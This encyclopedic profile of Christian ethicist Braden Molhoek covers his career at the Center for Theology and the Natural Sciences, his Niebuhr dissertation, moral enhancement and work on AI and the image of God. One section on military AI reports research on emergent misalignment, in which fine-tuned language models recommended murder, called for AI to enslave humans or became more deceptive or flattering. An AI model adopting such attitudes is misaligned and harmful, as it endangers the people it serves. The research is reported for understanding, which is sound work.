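# Braden Molhoek, ethicist of science and technology at the Graduate Theological Union

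## Education and posts in Berkeley

Braden Molhoek is a Christian ethicist who writes about how science and technology affect our idea of a human being. He directs the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS) in Berkeley, California, which is part of the Graduate Theological Union (GTU). He is also the GTU's Ian G. Barbour assistant professor of theology, science, ethics and technology. He started out in genetics, moved to bioethics and the technological enhancement of human beings, and has lately been working on artificial intelligence, including whether a machine could have virtues. His entry in the GTU's faculty directory, *Braden Molhoek*, lists him as a member of the core doctoral faculty. AI and Faith's profile, also titled *Braden Molhoek*, still listed him as director and assistant professor in August 2026. He has advised that organisation, which brings religious thought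 to debates about AI, since January 2024.

### The GTU and its science centre

The GTU is a consortium for the graduate study of religion. Its member seminaries, including a Jesuit school and a Lutheran one, train clergy in their own traditions. They share a doctoral programme and a group of centres covering Jewish, Islamic and Dharma studies as well as science.

Robert John Russell, a physicist who had taught for three years at Carleton College in Minnesota, moved his family to Berkeley in 1981 to found CTNS, the centre for science. According to the history in CTNS's *The Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences*, he originally planned to train future theologians and church leaders, to supply churches with resources for "an age of science and technology", and to run a public forum where scientists, technologists, clergy and ethicists could argue about moral and spiritual questions. Technology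 and ethics were therefore part of the plan from the beginning, though physics got most of the attention for a long time. The centre's best-known project, a collaboration of some twenty years with the Vatican Observatory, was about how God could act in a world that runs on natural laws. Russell proposed that God acts where quantum mechanics leaves an outcome open, and so breaks no law.

In 1991 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded a three-year CTNS study of the ethical and theological implications of the Human Genome Initiative. This was the NIH's first grant to a theological organisation.

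Russell calls his method "creative mutual interaction". In an interview for the GTU's *New CTNS Director*, Molhoek explained that it involves eight paths between science and religion, five from science to religion and three from religion to science. Most people in the field use only the first five. Russell has always held that the other three, through which theology informs science, are worth pursuing, even if they are harder to explain.

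### From genetics to ethics

Molhoek earned a B.A. in genetics and religion from Ohio Wesleyan University in May 2003. He graduated magna cum laude and won the university's Founder's Award for expository writing, according to the letter in which CTNS (2022) announced his appointment as director. Two years later he completed a Master of Theological Studies at Boston University School of Theology. Alongside the degree, he earned a certificate in science and religion from the Boston Theological Institute, a consortium, where he followed the bioethics track and took several courses with the ethicist Thomas Shannon.

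His adviser in Boston was Wesley Wildman, who had studied at the GTU and worked at CTNS. Wildman told him that the four places in the world to consider for work on science and religion were Boston, Oxford, Cambridge, and CTNS. Molhoek chose CTNS, partly for the centre and partly, he said, because the GTU had a strong ethics faculty. He entered the GTU in 2005 as a student of ethics and social theory, won the centre's Charles H. Townes fellowship for graduate students in 2007, and received his Ph.D. in the field in May 2016. He had a job at CTNS for nearly all of those eleven years.

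### The dissertation on Niebuhr

The dissertation's title, "Reinhold Niebuhr's Theological Anthropology in Light of Evolutionary Biology: Science Shaping Anthropology Shaping Ethics", is a fair summary of it. Theological anthropology is the part of theology that studies what a human being is. Niebuhr (1892–1971), an American Protestant theologian who wrote a great deal about politics, built most of his thought on it. Bob Patterson, in *Existential Anthropology*, calls the doctrine of human nature Niebuhr's chief contribution to theology and finds that it determines his ethics, his view of history and much else. Niebuhr had therefore already taken the last step in Molhoek's title, from anthropology to ethics.

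For Niebuhr, human beings are limited, needy, mortal animals who can also step back from themselves and imagine things without limit, and this makes them anxious. Anxiety drives people to create things. It is also the occasion for sin, though not yet sin itself, because people try to get rid of it by denying either their limits or their freedom. Pride denies the limits, as when a person, or quite often a nation or a class, treats its own power, knowledge or goodness as final. People fall into sensuality when they run away from their freedom and lose themselves in some appetite or distraction.

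On this account, original sin is the fact that everybody freely does one or the other. Langdon Gilkey's *On Niebuhr* devotes a chapter to the formula "inevitable but not necessary", which looks like a contradiction. Niebuhr accepted it because he thought the alternatives were worse. If sin were necessary, nobody would be responsible for it, and if people could avoid it, it would be hard to explain why nobody ever has.

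Original righteousness is less familiar than original sin. In older theology it meant the perfect condition of Adam and Eve before the Fall. Niebuhr did not believe there had been such a period. He took original righteousness to be what human nature still requires of each person, above all trust in God and love of others. People still feel this obligation even as they fail to meet it, and a bad conscience is evidence of it. Readers often miss this side of Niebuhr. In *Man the Sinner*, Patterson complains that too many of them have read the first volume of Niebuhr's Gifford Lectures, half of which is about sin, and have skipped or dismissed the second, which is about grace. Molhoek paired the two doctrines and tested both against biology.

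A theology without a historical Adam conflicts less with evolution than most do. In *The Twofold Character of Original Sin in the Real World*, George Murphy observes that discussions of original sin and science have mostly been about how the condition could have begun, given what scientists know about early humans, whereas most people need to know what it means now. Molhoek's project is closer to the second question. He starts from Niebuhr's criticism of how other theologians of his day had responded to science, sets out Niebuhr's anthropology in detail, and then focuses on original sin and original righteousness, revising parts of both in light of the natural sciences. Evolution can mostly add detail to Niebuhr's account of the animal side of human nature, since humans share ancestors with every other species and have inherited social instincts that they did not choose.

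Molhoek concludes that an anthropology taking this into account gives more moral weight to relationships, both among humans and between humans and the rest of creation. It also puts new emphasis on human responsibility. Here he uses the theologian Philip Hefner's phrase for humans, "created co-creators", meaning creatures of God who take part in creating.

The final chapter applies the result to three problems. The first is in virtue ethics, which starts from character rather than from rules or consequences. A virtue is a stable good disposition, such as courage or generosity. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by practising them among friends, and that good friends make each other better. Molhoek argues that original sin complicates this. If all the friends lean towards pride or escape, they can train each other in vices just as well, so virtue ethicists have to be more deliberate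 about the friendships they form. He later presented this material on sin, evolution and friendship at a conference in Oxford, according to the GTU's magazine Skylight (2019).

The second problem is the environment. Molhoek argues that the way humans treat other organisms can affect their relationship with God, and he wants to replace the usual Christian idea of stewardship with trusteeship. A trustee may draw some benefit from the trust but has to run it for the beneficiaries, in this case all of creation. A steward could look after a forest just to keep it yielding timber, but a trustee would also have to show that the forest's other inhabitants were flourishing.

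Molhoek's later work grew out of the third of these, genetic engineering. He argues that changes to human DNA could change human nature, and that both of Niebuhr's forms of sin are at work in the pursuit of biotechnology, so people need guidelines for telling its proper uses from improper ones. Pride appears in the wish to overcome every human limit, and sensuality, presumably, in the wish for a technical escape from the burdens of freedom. This account of motives is easy to follow, but the claim about DNA is harder to reconcile with Niebuhr, who located sin in what people do with their freedom. Editing a gene that affects aggression, for example, could leave the underlying human anxiety unchanged. The claim holds only if biology shapes human nature more deeply than Niebuhr allowed, which is more or less what Molhoek sets out to show in the dissertation.

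### From the accounts to the directorship

CTNS hired Molhoek in November 2005, during his first term as a doctoral student, as a research assistant on STARS, a programme funded by a grant from the John Templeton Foundation. STARS brought scientists and humanities scholars together in small teams to work on questions of "ultimate reality". Within a year he was running the programme's finances. In 2009 he moved up to a post that Russell calls program associate and Molhoek calls bookkeeper. He kept the accounts, drew up budgets and financial reports for the board, and worked with outside specialists on payroll and taxes.

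Molhoek managed CTNS's finances throughout its move into the GTU in 2015 and 2016, and built the budget projection for it, while finishing and defending his dissertation. Until 2015 the centre was an independent non-profit that paid its staff mainly from programme grants, according to CTNS's *The Center*. Its one large permanent asset was a professorship named after Ian Barbour, whose *Issues in Science and Religion* (1966) had more or less started the modern field. Barbour gave the centre a million dollars from his 1999 Templeton Prize, and the board used the gift to create the chair in 2006. By 2012 the fund held nearly two million dollars. When the centre became a GTU programme, the Templeton Foundation provided $1.3 million for running costs. The board transferred the chair and two fellowship funds, together worth about $2.1 million, in December 2015, and the journal and remaining programmes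 the following May, according to the GTU's *CTNS Turns 35* (2016).

Molhoek did not move straight from his doctorate to a professorship. In Boston University's alumni profile *Braden Molhoek*, written soon after he graduated, he says he is staying on at the centre and teaching as an adjunct "while seeking full time teaching positions". For the next six years he combined several posts. He became a lecturer in science, technology and ethics at the GTU in 2016, a post funded by CTNS, and continued to keep the centre's books.

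In the spring of 2017, Molhoek and Russell taught a new course on bioethics for doctoral students and future ministers. They combined Barbour's writing on science, religion and technology with the approach of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who ask doctors and researchers to weigh respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. These principles help someone decide a case, while the virtue ethics of Molhoek's dissertation concerns the character of the person deciding. Molhoek's part of the course covered stem cell research, genetic engineering and transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. In 2019 he taught an introduction to bioethics.

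From 2018 he also taught at Santa Clara University as an adjunct lecturer in the School of Engineering. He taught Software Ethics and Ethical Issues in Bioengineering to graduate engineering students, starting some years before AI became his main subject.

Molhoek's only ties to the University of Notre Dame in this period were a conference talk and a book chapter. He spoke about injustice in graduate education and academic publishing at a London meeting on science and virtue, held by the university's Center for Theology, Science, and Human Flourishing. The University of Notre Dame Press published the resulting chapter, "The Umbra of Injustice". Its subjects include graduate students' health and job prospects, which he knew at first hand.

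He also gives an affiliation with the University of Pretoria in South Africa on papers from 2021 and 2022. The 2021 paper appeared in *HTS Teologiese Studies*, a South African theology journal. Neither the GTU's directory nor Russell's account of Molhoek's career lists Pretoria among his posts, so the affiliation was probably a research association rather than a job.

In the CTNS letter of 21 January 2022, Russell, who was due to retire that June, announced Molhoek's appointment. Russell had written four goals for the search. The new director should continue the academic work in theology and science, and extend it to ethics and technology. The GTU should promote someone from within, to preserve the centre's "institutional 'memory'" and reward commitment to it. The arrangement should draw on the endowment only at a reasonable rate. Russell concluded that Molhoek met all four goals, citing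 his doctorate in ethics, his publications on enhancement and AI, a lecture at a US Army ethics symposium, and his sixteen years in the office.

This is a predecessor's recommendation, written for the centre's friends and donors. It contains no criticism and mentions no other candidate, though the third goal would have ruled out anyone from outside anyway. It is still strong evidence of what the centre wanted. Russell cared most about the second goal. He called the appointment "a landmark expansion" of the centre's mission and gave two practical reasons. Ethics and technology would attract doctoral students who would not have come for theology and science alone, and would open up new sources of grants. Skylight's *A Lifelong Commitment to Theology & Science* (2021), a tribute to Russell, had said before the appointment that the centre meant to take up ethics and technology.

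The centre had studied the ethics of the genome in 1991, so "landmark" is a little strong, but the job did change. Russell had been professor of theology and science. Molhoek took over in the summer of 2022 as an assistant professor, with ethics and technology added to the title. He played down the change, telling the GTU that gene editing, transhumanism and AI were "a natural expansion" of the centre's mission. He said he and Russell differed partly in training, since Russell is a physicist and he had studied genetics. CTNS still describes its central scientific focus as physics, cosmology, evolutionary biology and genetics, and lists technology among its additional topics.

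The centre's funding is still modest for its aims. In 2017 the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala pledged $2 million, and the GTU renamed the centre after him, though it goes by its original name today. According to its own history, the centre has yet to fund a tenurable Barbour chair or a permanent staff. One early grant under Molhoek, $15,000 from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, supported a project on science, technology and the environment (GTU, *Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences is Awarded a $15,000 Grant*, 2024).

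### The journal

CTNS also publishes *Theology and Science*, a peer-reviewed quarterly that began in 2003. Russell founded it with Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian at the GTU. They decided early on to invite authors from outside Christianity but to ask each to write from within a particular tradition, to avoid the vagueness of much inter-religious writing. The journal now publishes a good deal about AI, including an editorial series with AI and Faith (CTNS 2024).

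Molhoek directs the centre that owns the journal, but he does not appear among its editors. In Patheos' *Robert John Russell* (2023), a tribute for Russell's retirement, Peters names himself and Russell as co-editors, Alan Weissenbacher as managing editor and Dongwhi Kim as book review editor. He mentions Molhoek only as the new director and professor. An older CTNS staff list shows the same division of work, with Molhoek responsible for finances.

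Molhoek has written for the journal several times. Early in 2016, a few months before he received his doctorate, he published an article there on AI, transhumanism and sensuality, the less famous of the two kinds of sin Niebuhr described. He published a paper on genetic moral enhancement in 2018. In August 2022, during his first summer as director, he replied to the theologian Adam Pryor, who had asked what it would mean for Christian theology if there were life on other planets but none of it was intelligent.

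## Virtue, human purpose and the turn to AI

Molhoek first wrote about AI as a place where people might one day store their minds. In *Sensuality and altering anthropology in artificial intelligence and transhumanism* (2016), his earliest listed publication on the subject, he replied to Noreen Herzfeld, who works in both theology and computer science. In *More than information*, Herzfeld (2016) had criticised the belief that a person is essentially the information held in the connections of a brain. If this belief were true, a computer could in principle copy the information, and the person would survive death.

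Herzfeld calls this a new version of Descartes' split between mind and body, according to the abstract in CTNS's *J.K. Russell Research Conference with Noreen Herzfeld, More than Information*. People learn and act through their bodies, she argues, and without a body they could not feel emotion, so they would have neither human-like intelligence nor compassion. Following Niebuhr, she also sees the hope of making ourselves immortal as pride.

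Molhoek's title also refers to sensuality, Niebuhr's other sin, presumably because someone might also want to leave the body behind to escape its demands, or hand decisions to a machine to avoid making them. The phrase "altering anthropology" recalls his worry, in his dissertation, about changes to human nature.

### Why an edited gene cannot make someone virtuous

Two years later he returned to genetics in *Raising the Virtuous Bar* (2018), where he asked whether virtue ethics permits moral enhancement, the use of technology such as gene editing or brain implants to make people behave better, and whether such enhancement is possible. His narrower questions included whether particular genes incline people towards virtuous behaviour, whether changes that children inherit differ morally from changes confined to one patient's body, and whether editing is the best method. He concluded that gene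 editing is permissible and could strengthen a person's disposition to behave morally, but cannot create virtue.

One reason is that people acquire virtues by habit, which takes time, and someone who has just had a gene edited has not yet practised them. Editing an embryo would not change this, because the child would still have to grow up and learn to be generous or brave.

The paper takes its title from the other reason, which Molhoek restated briefly in *Engineering Telos* (2019), using empathy as the example. For Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who built on him, a moral virtue lies at a mean, the right amount of a feeling or action between too much and too little. The right amount differs from person to person. Aristotle compared this to food, since a champion wrestler's dinner would be far too much for a beginner. Molhoek adds that a person's mean depends partly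 on natural capacities. If an edit raises the capacity, it raises the mean as well, so the person can do more but also ought to do more, and may be no nearer to virtue than before.

Suppose a nurse works on a ward with ten frightened patients. She notices that four are frightened and stops to talk to three, so she falls slightly short of what someone with her perception should do. Then an edit doubles her empathy, and she notices eight and talks to four. The ward is better off because one more patient has company. But she now walks past four patients whose fear she can see, instead of one. By Molhoek's standard, her character has, if anything, got worse, even though her conduct has improved. She could also miss the mean in the other direction, by becoming so absorbed in one patient's distress that she neglects the rest.

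Tying the mean to individual capacity is the weak step. Some scholars think Aristotle's phrase "relative to us" means relative to human beings in general, in which case editing one person's genes would not change the mean. If the mean did depend on individual capacity, someone who can barely perceive other people's distress would have a very low mean and could apparently reach it by doing almost nothing, but few people would call that person virtuous. The argument from habit has neither problem, and it is enough by itself to show that editing does not produce virtue.

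### Intelligence, empathy and memory

Molhoek was more hopeful about enhancement in *Intelligence, empathy, and memory* (2021). He looked for capacities whose enhancement would lead to more moral behaviour, and chose the three in the title. He wrote the paper for a research project on theology and nature that Johan Buitendag directed at the University of Pretoria, which is why it lists a Pretoria affiliation.

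Molhoek starts with a 2019 study by Guo and colleagues, who found that more intelligent people report more prosocial behaviour, meaning voluntary acts that benefit others, such as sharing and helping. He does not think such behaviour is enough, because people also have to cooperate to wage war or commit genocide, and they can give money away to gain influence. Empathy alone is also unreliable. People feel it more easily for those who resemble them, so it can get in the way of justice. Molhoek proposes that intelligence and empathy correct each other. Empathy makes a person take someone else's situation seriously, and intelligence lets them check whether the resulting partiality is appropriate. He describes moral concern as an "emergent property" of the two together.

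That claim goes beyond the study. Guo and colleagues found that higher cognitive ability contributes to more empathic responses, which in turn make people more willing to help. If so, raising intelligence should also raise empathy to some extent, and the finding gives no particular reason to enhance both. The study also relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and it found that highly intelligent people tend to identify themselves as moral, which is not quite the same as being moral. Molhoek's argument about partiality is plausible without the study, but he presents it as the study's conclusion.

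Molhoek connects memory to prudence, the virtue of practical wisdom. A prudent person decides what to do by drawing on experience of earlier cases, so better storage or recall should improve moral deliberation. He also imagines implanting the memories of people known for their goodness, which would give the recipient more experience to draw on than one life provides. Willows was less hopeful in *Supplementing Virtue* (2017), which appeared in the same journal as Molhoek's 2018 paper. He found the initial case for moral enhancement compelling, but thought the proposed enhancements appeared unable to create or improve prudence and so could not by themselves lead to a life of virtue. Molhoek's memory proposal could answer this objection, but only if remembering someone else's hard choice teaches roughly what making it would have taught, which is doubtful on Molhoek's own account of habit.

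He acknowledges that people can do little of this. Of the three methods he reviews, the genetic one does worst. One study he cites attributes 13% of the variation in empathy between people to genes and gender combined. Training raises IQ by about 5 to 20 points, but the gain fades once the training stops. Adolescents who played a video game designed to teach empathy got better at reading emotions if they spent longer on the relevant part, but their behavior didn't change afterwards.

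He finds brain implants more promising. Researchers funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, recorded how neurons in the hippocampus fired while people formed memories, then stimulated the same areas in the same patterns. Retention of visual information rose by 35%. The closest he found to implanting new memories was an experiment in which scientists gave mice a liking or dislike for acetophenone, a smell the animals had never encountered, which is far from giving a person the memories of a saint.

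Molhoek's 2018 and 2021 papers are mostly consistent, because the earlier claim is about virtue and the later one is about conduct. They seem to conflict because he first says that raising a capacity does not make anyone better, then proposes raising three capacities to make people behave better. The nurse's edit did not improve her character, but it still gave a fourth patient somebody to talk to. Molhoek conceded in 2018 that editing could strengthen the disposition to moral behaviour, and in 2021 he says that intelligence and empathy contribute to the virtues without being virtues.

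Molhoek argues that moral enhancement should come before other kinds of enhancement, or at least alongside them. He thinks it would do more for society than, for example, radically longer lives for those who could afford them. He also follows the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who warn that making everyone cleverer would speed up science and the development of means of mass destruction, so that a corrupt or careless minority could do terrible harm. John Harris, another philosopher, disputes their position. Molhoek adds that if moral enhancement comes first, people with greater moral capacities will help plan and test later enhancements, which he thinks is safer.

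But Molhoek had already said that greater moral capacity does not amount to virtue. Researchers with enhanced empathy would make the next enhancement safer only if they used that empathy, and nothing in the 2018 paper guarantees that they would. A second difficulty, which he doesn't discuss, is that intelligence is one of his three moral enhancements and also the one Persson and Savulescu fear, so society could not complete the moral enhancements first and leave cognitive enhancement for later. His most practical suggestion, which avoids both problems, is to improve schools and nutrition. He says this would have a more immediate and arguably greater effect than expensive research into genes that each explain a few percentage points of intelligence.

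### The purposes of soldiers and machines

By the time of the 2021 paper, Molhoek had already tried a different approach to enhancement, which he could also apply to machines. In *Engineering Telos*, he asks what a being is for. The paper is about large-scale combat and appeared in the *InterAgency Journal* of the Simons Center at Fort Leavenworth, a US Army post in Kansas. It is probably connected with the Army symposium lecture that Russell mentioned in 2022.

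*Telos* is Aristotle's word for the purpose built into a thing. An acorn's telos is to become an oak, and a thing does well when it lives according to its purpose. Molhoek acknowledges that most biologists today see no purpose in evolution, but he keeps the concept for ethics. He describes the human telos using five inclinations that Aquinas attributed to human beings: to survive, reproduce, educate the young, live in society and seek truth. He thinks all five still hold, although he is least sure about seeking truth.

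The list and the next step come from Brian Patrick Green, a colleague at Santa Clara University who directs technology ethics at its Markkula Center. Green starts from a principle of Aquinas's school that action follows being, meaning that what a thing does depends on what it is. So if human powers of action have changed, human nature may have changed too.

The "may" is important because new powers can come from a new tool rather than a changed nature. A pilot can do something that no human could do in the thirteenth century, and nobody thinks pilots belong to another species. The principle therefore needs some other way to tell the two apart. In practice, Molhoek looks at what people want. If enhancement made soldiers disregard survival and reproduction, their own or their enemies', he would doubt that they were human in the way the rest of us are. They would live for victory, whatever the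 consequences, and would find it difficult or impossible to live in society afterwards.

This is a better test, though it has to require losing the inclination and not just overriding it, because soldiers already give their lives for each other and Aquinas, a friar, had no children. Molhoek returned to the problem in *Provoked by Provocation, Human virtue and Telos* (2026), a reply to Green which asks whether virtue could help define how much change would make a new form of humanity.

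Most of the enhancements in the 2019 paper are much milder. Molhoek takes the five inclinations in turn and considers synthetic blood that slows bleeding, faster reflexes, and contact lenses that track incoming fire. He finds it hard not to endorse these, at least tacitly, because they keep soldiers alive. He is warier of backing up a soldier's mind, because commanders might begin to treat bodies as replaceable and expect soldiers to take more risks. Genetic enhancements would be hard to keep secret, because any casualty or prisoner would carry the full design in every cell. He also suggests the military might offer veterans enhancements to help them in civilian life.

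Molhoek interprets some of the headings loosely. Under reproduction he discusses whether an enemy could copy the technology, and he treats seeking truth as a matter of accurate battlefield intelligence, which is far from what Aquinas meant.

The same list applies differently to AI because people would decide which inclinations a machine has. An expensive military robot would probably have some drive to preserve itself, but a self-guiding missile has to destroy itself to do its job. For AI systems, Molhoek takes reproduction to mean designing their successors. This could produce better programs, but people might be unable to understand them, so he wants such systems to be able to explain to humans what they are learning and what is changing. He doubts that anyone could program a machine to determine what is true. He considers the inclination to live in society the most important one for AI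 in combat.

### Would an AI that kills enemies turn on everyone?

Molhoek fears that AI might end up with a mainly military role and no other place in society. If people then program it to kill humans, it could come to understand its relationship with all humans, including civilians and friendly forces, in terms of killing. A system taught to value human life, and to disable or avoid human targets, would start from a better relationship. He grants that sending machines against enemy soldiers is attractive because fewer of one's own would die, but he still advises restricting AI in large-scale combat to gathering intelligence and disabling nonhuman targets.

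Molhoek's second argument draws on the philosopher Patrick Lin and does not depend on the machine developing attitudes toward people. Lin has argued that a weapon that kills with every shot violates human dignity and may break the laws of war. Not every enemy soldier chose to fight. Molhoek also cites a Red Cross guideline that new weapons should not kill more than a quarter of the time.

The first argument assumes that a narrow purpose will spread into a general attitude. Molhoek offers no evidence for this beyond science fiction, and human experience gives it mixed support at best. Armies have trained millions of people to kill, and most of them did not come to see everyone as a target. But those soldiers had been children, neighbours and often parents before they enlisted, and Molhoek is worried about a machine with no other role.

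Experiments on language models have since provided some evidence, though the comparison is not Molhoek's. He was writing about six years before *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account of work first reported in 2025. The researchers took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Some answers recommended murder, and some declared that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

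Training on a narrow task can therefore produce something like a general attitude, including an attitude to humanity, which makes Molhoek's premise much more believable than it was in 2019. But Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code in examples where the user openly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, and those models did not go bad in a similar way. The researchers suggest that the apparent intent behind the training examples matters as well as their content. A military system that kills under open and lawful orders might be more like the classroom case than the sabotage case. If so, training a machine to kill would be most dangerous where the killing looked malicious, which is a narrower claim than Molhoek's.

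Later studies also suggest that the spread is more predictable and less uniform than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the distance between a question and the training material predicts how badly a retrained model answers it. This is a concern for military use, because questions about civilians are fairly close to questions about enemy soldiers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including hostility to humans, in eight models after training on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall score could differ a lot in which behaviours had got worse, so a system might become more flattering or deceptive without becoming especially hostile to people.

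Researchers disagree about how easy the problem is to prevent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 openly available models and found that the effect appears late, after a model has nearly finished learning its task, so developers can often avoid it by stopping training sooner. Betley and colleagues found that the effect and the learning of the task overlapped in the model they tracked, and doubted that early stopping would be a simple fix. All of these experiments used language models. An image recogniser in a missile has no views about humanity that training could corrupt, so Molhoek's argument fits weapons built around general-purpose AI much better than simpler ones.

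Armed forces now use AI for more than Molhoek recommended. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. Maven reportedly used a model made by Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web. This use falls between Molhoek's categories because finding a target is intelligence gathering, which he allows, but the target may be a building with people inside.

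### Work and citizenship

Molhoek had meanwhile been thinking about AI's effects on civilians. He wrote a chapter on unemployment, second-class citizenship and religious engagement for Hrynkow's collection *Spiritualities, ethics, and implications of human enhancement and artificial intelligence* (2020). Most of the collection came out of a November 2017 conference in Vancouver, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known advocate of merging humans with machines, gave the keynote.

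The chapter treats unemployment as a health problem. It draws on the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who held that, besides paying people, a job structures their time, brings them into regular contact with others, gives them a shared purpose and a sense of who they are, and keeps them active. Losing all of this at once helps explain why unemployment and depression so often occur together. If Jahoda is right, replacing lost wages with a basic income would address only part of the damage from automation.

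On citizenship, Molhoek cites the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a state may not keep a permanent class of residents who work there and obey its laws but can never become citizens. Hrynkow describes the chapter as applying the ethics of AI to transhumanism. Citizenship is relevant to both subjects because both technologies could leave some people with a lower standing than others. Molhoek also refers to *Gattaca*, the 1997 film about a society that reserves its good jobs for people with selected genes. The chapter ends with how AI and transhumanism might change religious engagement. Molhoek also returns to Herzfeld when discussing the image of God.

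## Whether a machine could bear the image of God

According to the first chapter of Genesis, God made human beings in the image of God. The chapter does not explain what the image is, and theologians have proposed many answers. In *The scope of human creative action*, Molhoek (2022) collected seven of them and asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would also bear the image. He submitted the article in May 2022, shortly before becoming director of CTNS.

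Molhoek uses "AGI" to mean AI that can learn and reason across domains at least as well as humans. Deep Blue played chess and AlphaGo played Go, and people would have had to rework either program for any other task. He thought such task-specific systems were still the realistic future of AI and would take over work that is dangerous, tedious or cheaper to automate.

AI has become much more general since then. A single model can now hold a conversation, write software and work on mathematical research. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes having Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI, translate about 535,000 lines of software into the programming language Rust in 11 days.

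### Seven models of the image

Molhoek calls the seven answers models:

- Substantive: humans have a quality that other creatures lack, usually reason.
- Functional: humans have a job to do for God, which theologians used to call dominion over the earth and now more often call stewardship.
- Relational: the image lies in the relationships that humans have with God and with each other.
- Moral: humans know good from evil, as God does.
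- Proleptic: the image is what humanity will become in God's new creation, of which Christ was a foretaste.
- Election: God chose humans, from among several similar species, for a special service.
- Created co-creator: humans share in God's work of creating, which is the idea of Hefner's that Molhoek had used in his dissertation.

The substantive, functional and relational models come from Herzfeld's *Creating in Our Own Image* (2002), where she finds the same three ideas in the history of AI. Early researchers treated intelligence as a property, the ability to reason by rules, and tried to reproduce it in symbols. Later ones settled for programs that did a human job by any means, such as Deep Blue, which played chess by searching 200 million moves a second. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, makes intelligence a matter of relating to someone. Herzfeld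 prefers the relational model for people too. She says that a 93-year-old friend who can now do very little is still in the image of God.

Moritz (2012), in *Chosen by God*, rejects any model that rests on abilities only humans have. He says that Genesis never connects the image with an ability and that it uses the same Hebrew phrase, "living souls", for humans and animals. He argues that God chose *Homo sapiens* from among the animals much as God later chose Israel from among the nations, and not because they were better than the rest. This view has the advantage that small children and people with severe mental disabilities bear the image fully, whether or not they can reason.

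### Sub-creators and co-creators

Molhoek focuses mostly on the idea of the created co-creator. In *Theology's Truth and Scientific Formulation*, Hefner presented this idea as a theory modeled on scientific theories. He proposed that the purpose of *Homo sapiens* is to stretch the systems of nature so that they can take part freely in God's purposes. Evolution has produced an animal that can choose its actions and is responsible for them.

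Theologians disagree about how much the "co-" in "co-creator" means. Molhoek quotes Peters (2018), who holds in *"Imago Dei", DNA, and the Transhuman Way* that humans make nothing totally new, because only God creates from nothing. But Peterson (2004), in *The Created Co-Creator*, says Hefner meant a partnership with God, and contrasts this with the "safer" word "sub-creator", from J.R.R. Tolkien's essay on fairy stories.

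Molhoek uses Lego to explain the difference between a sub-creator and a co-creator. A sub-creator can follow the instructions or build something nobody has thought of before, but only with the bricks in the box. A true co-creator can also bring in paper or modelling clay. If humans are sub-creators, they would assemble an AGI from God's materials and God would still be its real maker, so it might bear God's image but not theirs. If humans are co-creators, they would make it directly, and it would bear what Molhoek calls "the image of humanity".

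But for a Christian, the paper and the clay also come from God, so someone who adds them to the box has more materials but is still rearranging what was already there. Peterson draws the line better. His sub-creator works on what somebody else has already thought out, while his co-creator has no blueprint and faces an open future. In Lego terms, all the bricks could come from God, but there would be no picture on the box, and God and humans would work out together what to build.

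That preserves the idea of partnership, but it also leaves Peters and Peterson closer together than Molhoek suggests. Peters can hold that every brick comes from God and still let humans build new things. In *Techno-Secularism, Religion, and the Created Co-Creator*, Peters (2005) writes that newness belongs to human creativity as well as to God's. He and Peterson could still disagree about whether God has already settled what the finished thing will be. Freeman (2021) offers a way to avoid even this disagreement by comparing God to an author, who does not compete with the characters for control of the story. If he is right, the same act could be fully human and fully God's, and nobody would have to choose between the two readings.

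### The conclusions about AGI

Molhoek goes through the models twice, once for each reading, and asks whether AGI would bear the image of God.

| Model | If humans are sub-creators | If humans are true co-creators |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Yes, if its reason matches or surpasses ours | The same |
| Functional | Possible; a full AGI could share in stewardship | Less certain, because humans would probably build it for their own purposes, though these could extend or assist the human role |
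| Relational | Unclear, because it may lack emotions, though networked AGIs might form closer communities than ours | The same |
| Moral | Possible in theory, if it can deliberate morally | It could probably deliberate, but might inherit human moral failings, so it is unclear whether it would really know good from evil |
| Proleptic | No, if it remains distinct from future humans; unclear if they merge with AI | No, if it remains distinct from humans |
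| Election | The clearest no; God could choose AGI instead of humans, but this is highly unlikely | Still unlikely, though less so |
| Created co-creator | Yes, as another sub-creator, if it can learn and act as humans can | Yes, and most likely as a full creative partner |

The dispute about co-creation changes surprisingly few of the answers. Where it does, giving humans a larger role mostly weakens the case that a machine could bear God's image, because God would then create the machine through people who have their own purposes and faults.

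Molhoek's doubts about the relational model mainly concern emotion, which he thinks may be necessary for relating to others as humans do. But Herzfeld points out that for Karl Barth, the Swiss theologian behind this model, the image is the relationship itself, not the capacity for one. By that standard, even an AGI with a rich emotional life would bear the image only if God entered a relationship with it, which brings the model quite close to election.

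Barth also held that in a real encounter, two people must be open with each other, speak and listen, and help each other gladly, meaning without compulsion. Herzfeld concludes that a machine would need self-consciousness and free will to meet these conditions. AGIs that merely exchanged data quickly would fall well short, so Molhoek's suggestion about networks is not much help. Marius Dorobantu, who also writes on theology and AI, doubts that even a conscious machine would resemble us. He thinks it might have full access to its own memory and a very different sense of time, and so think in categories that humans cannot imagine.

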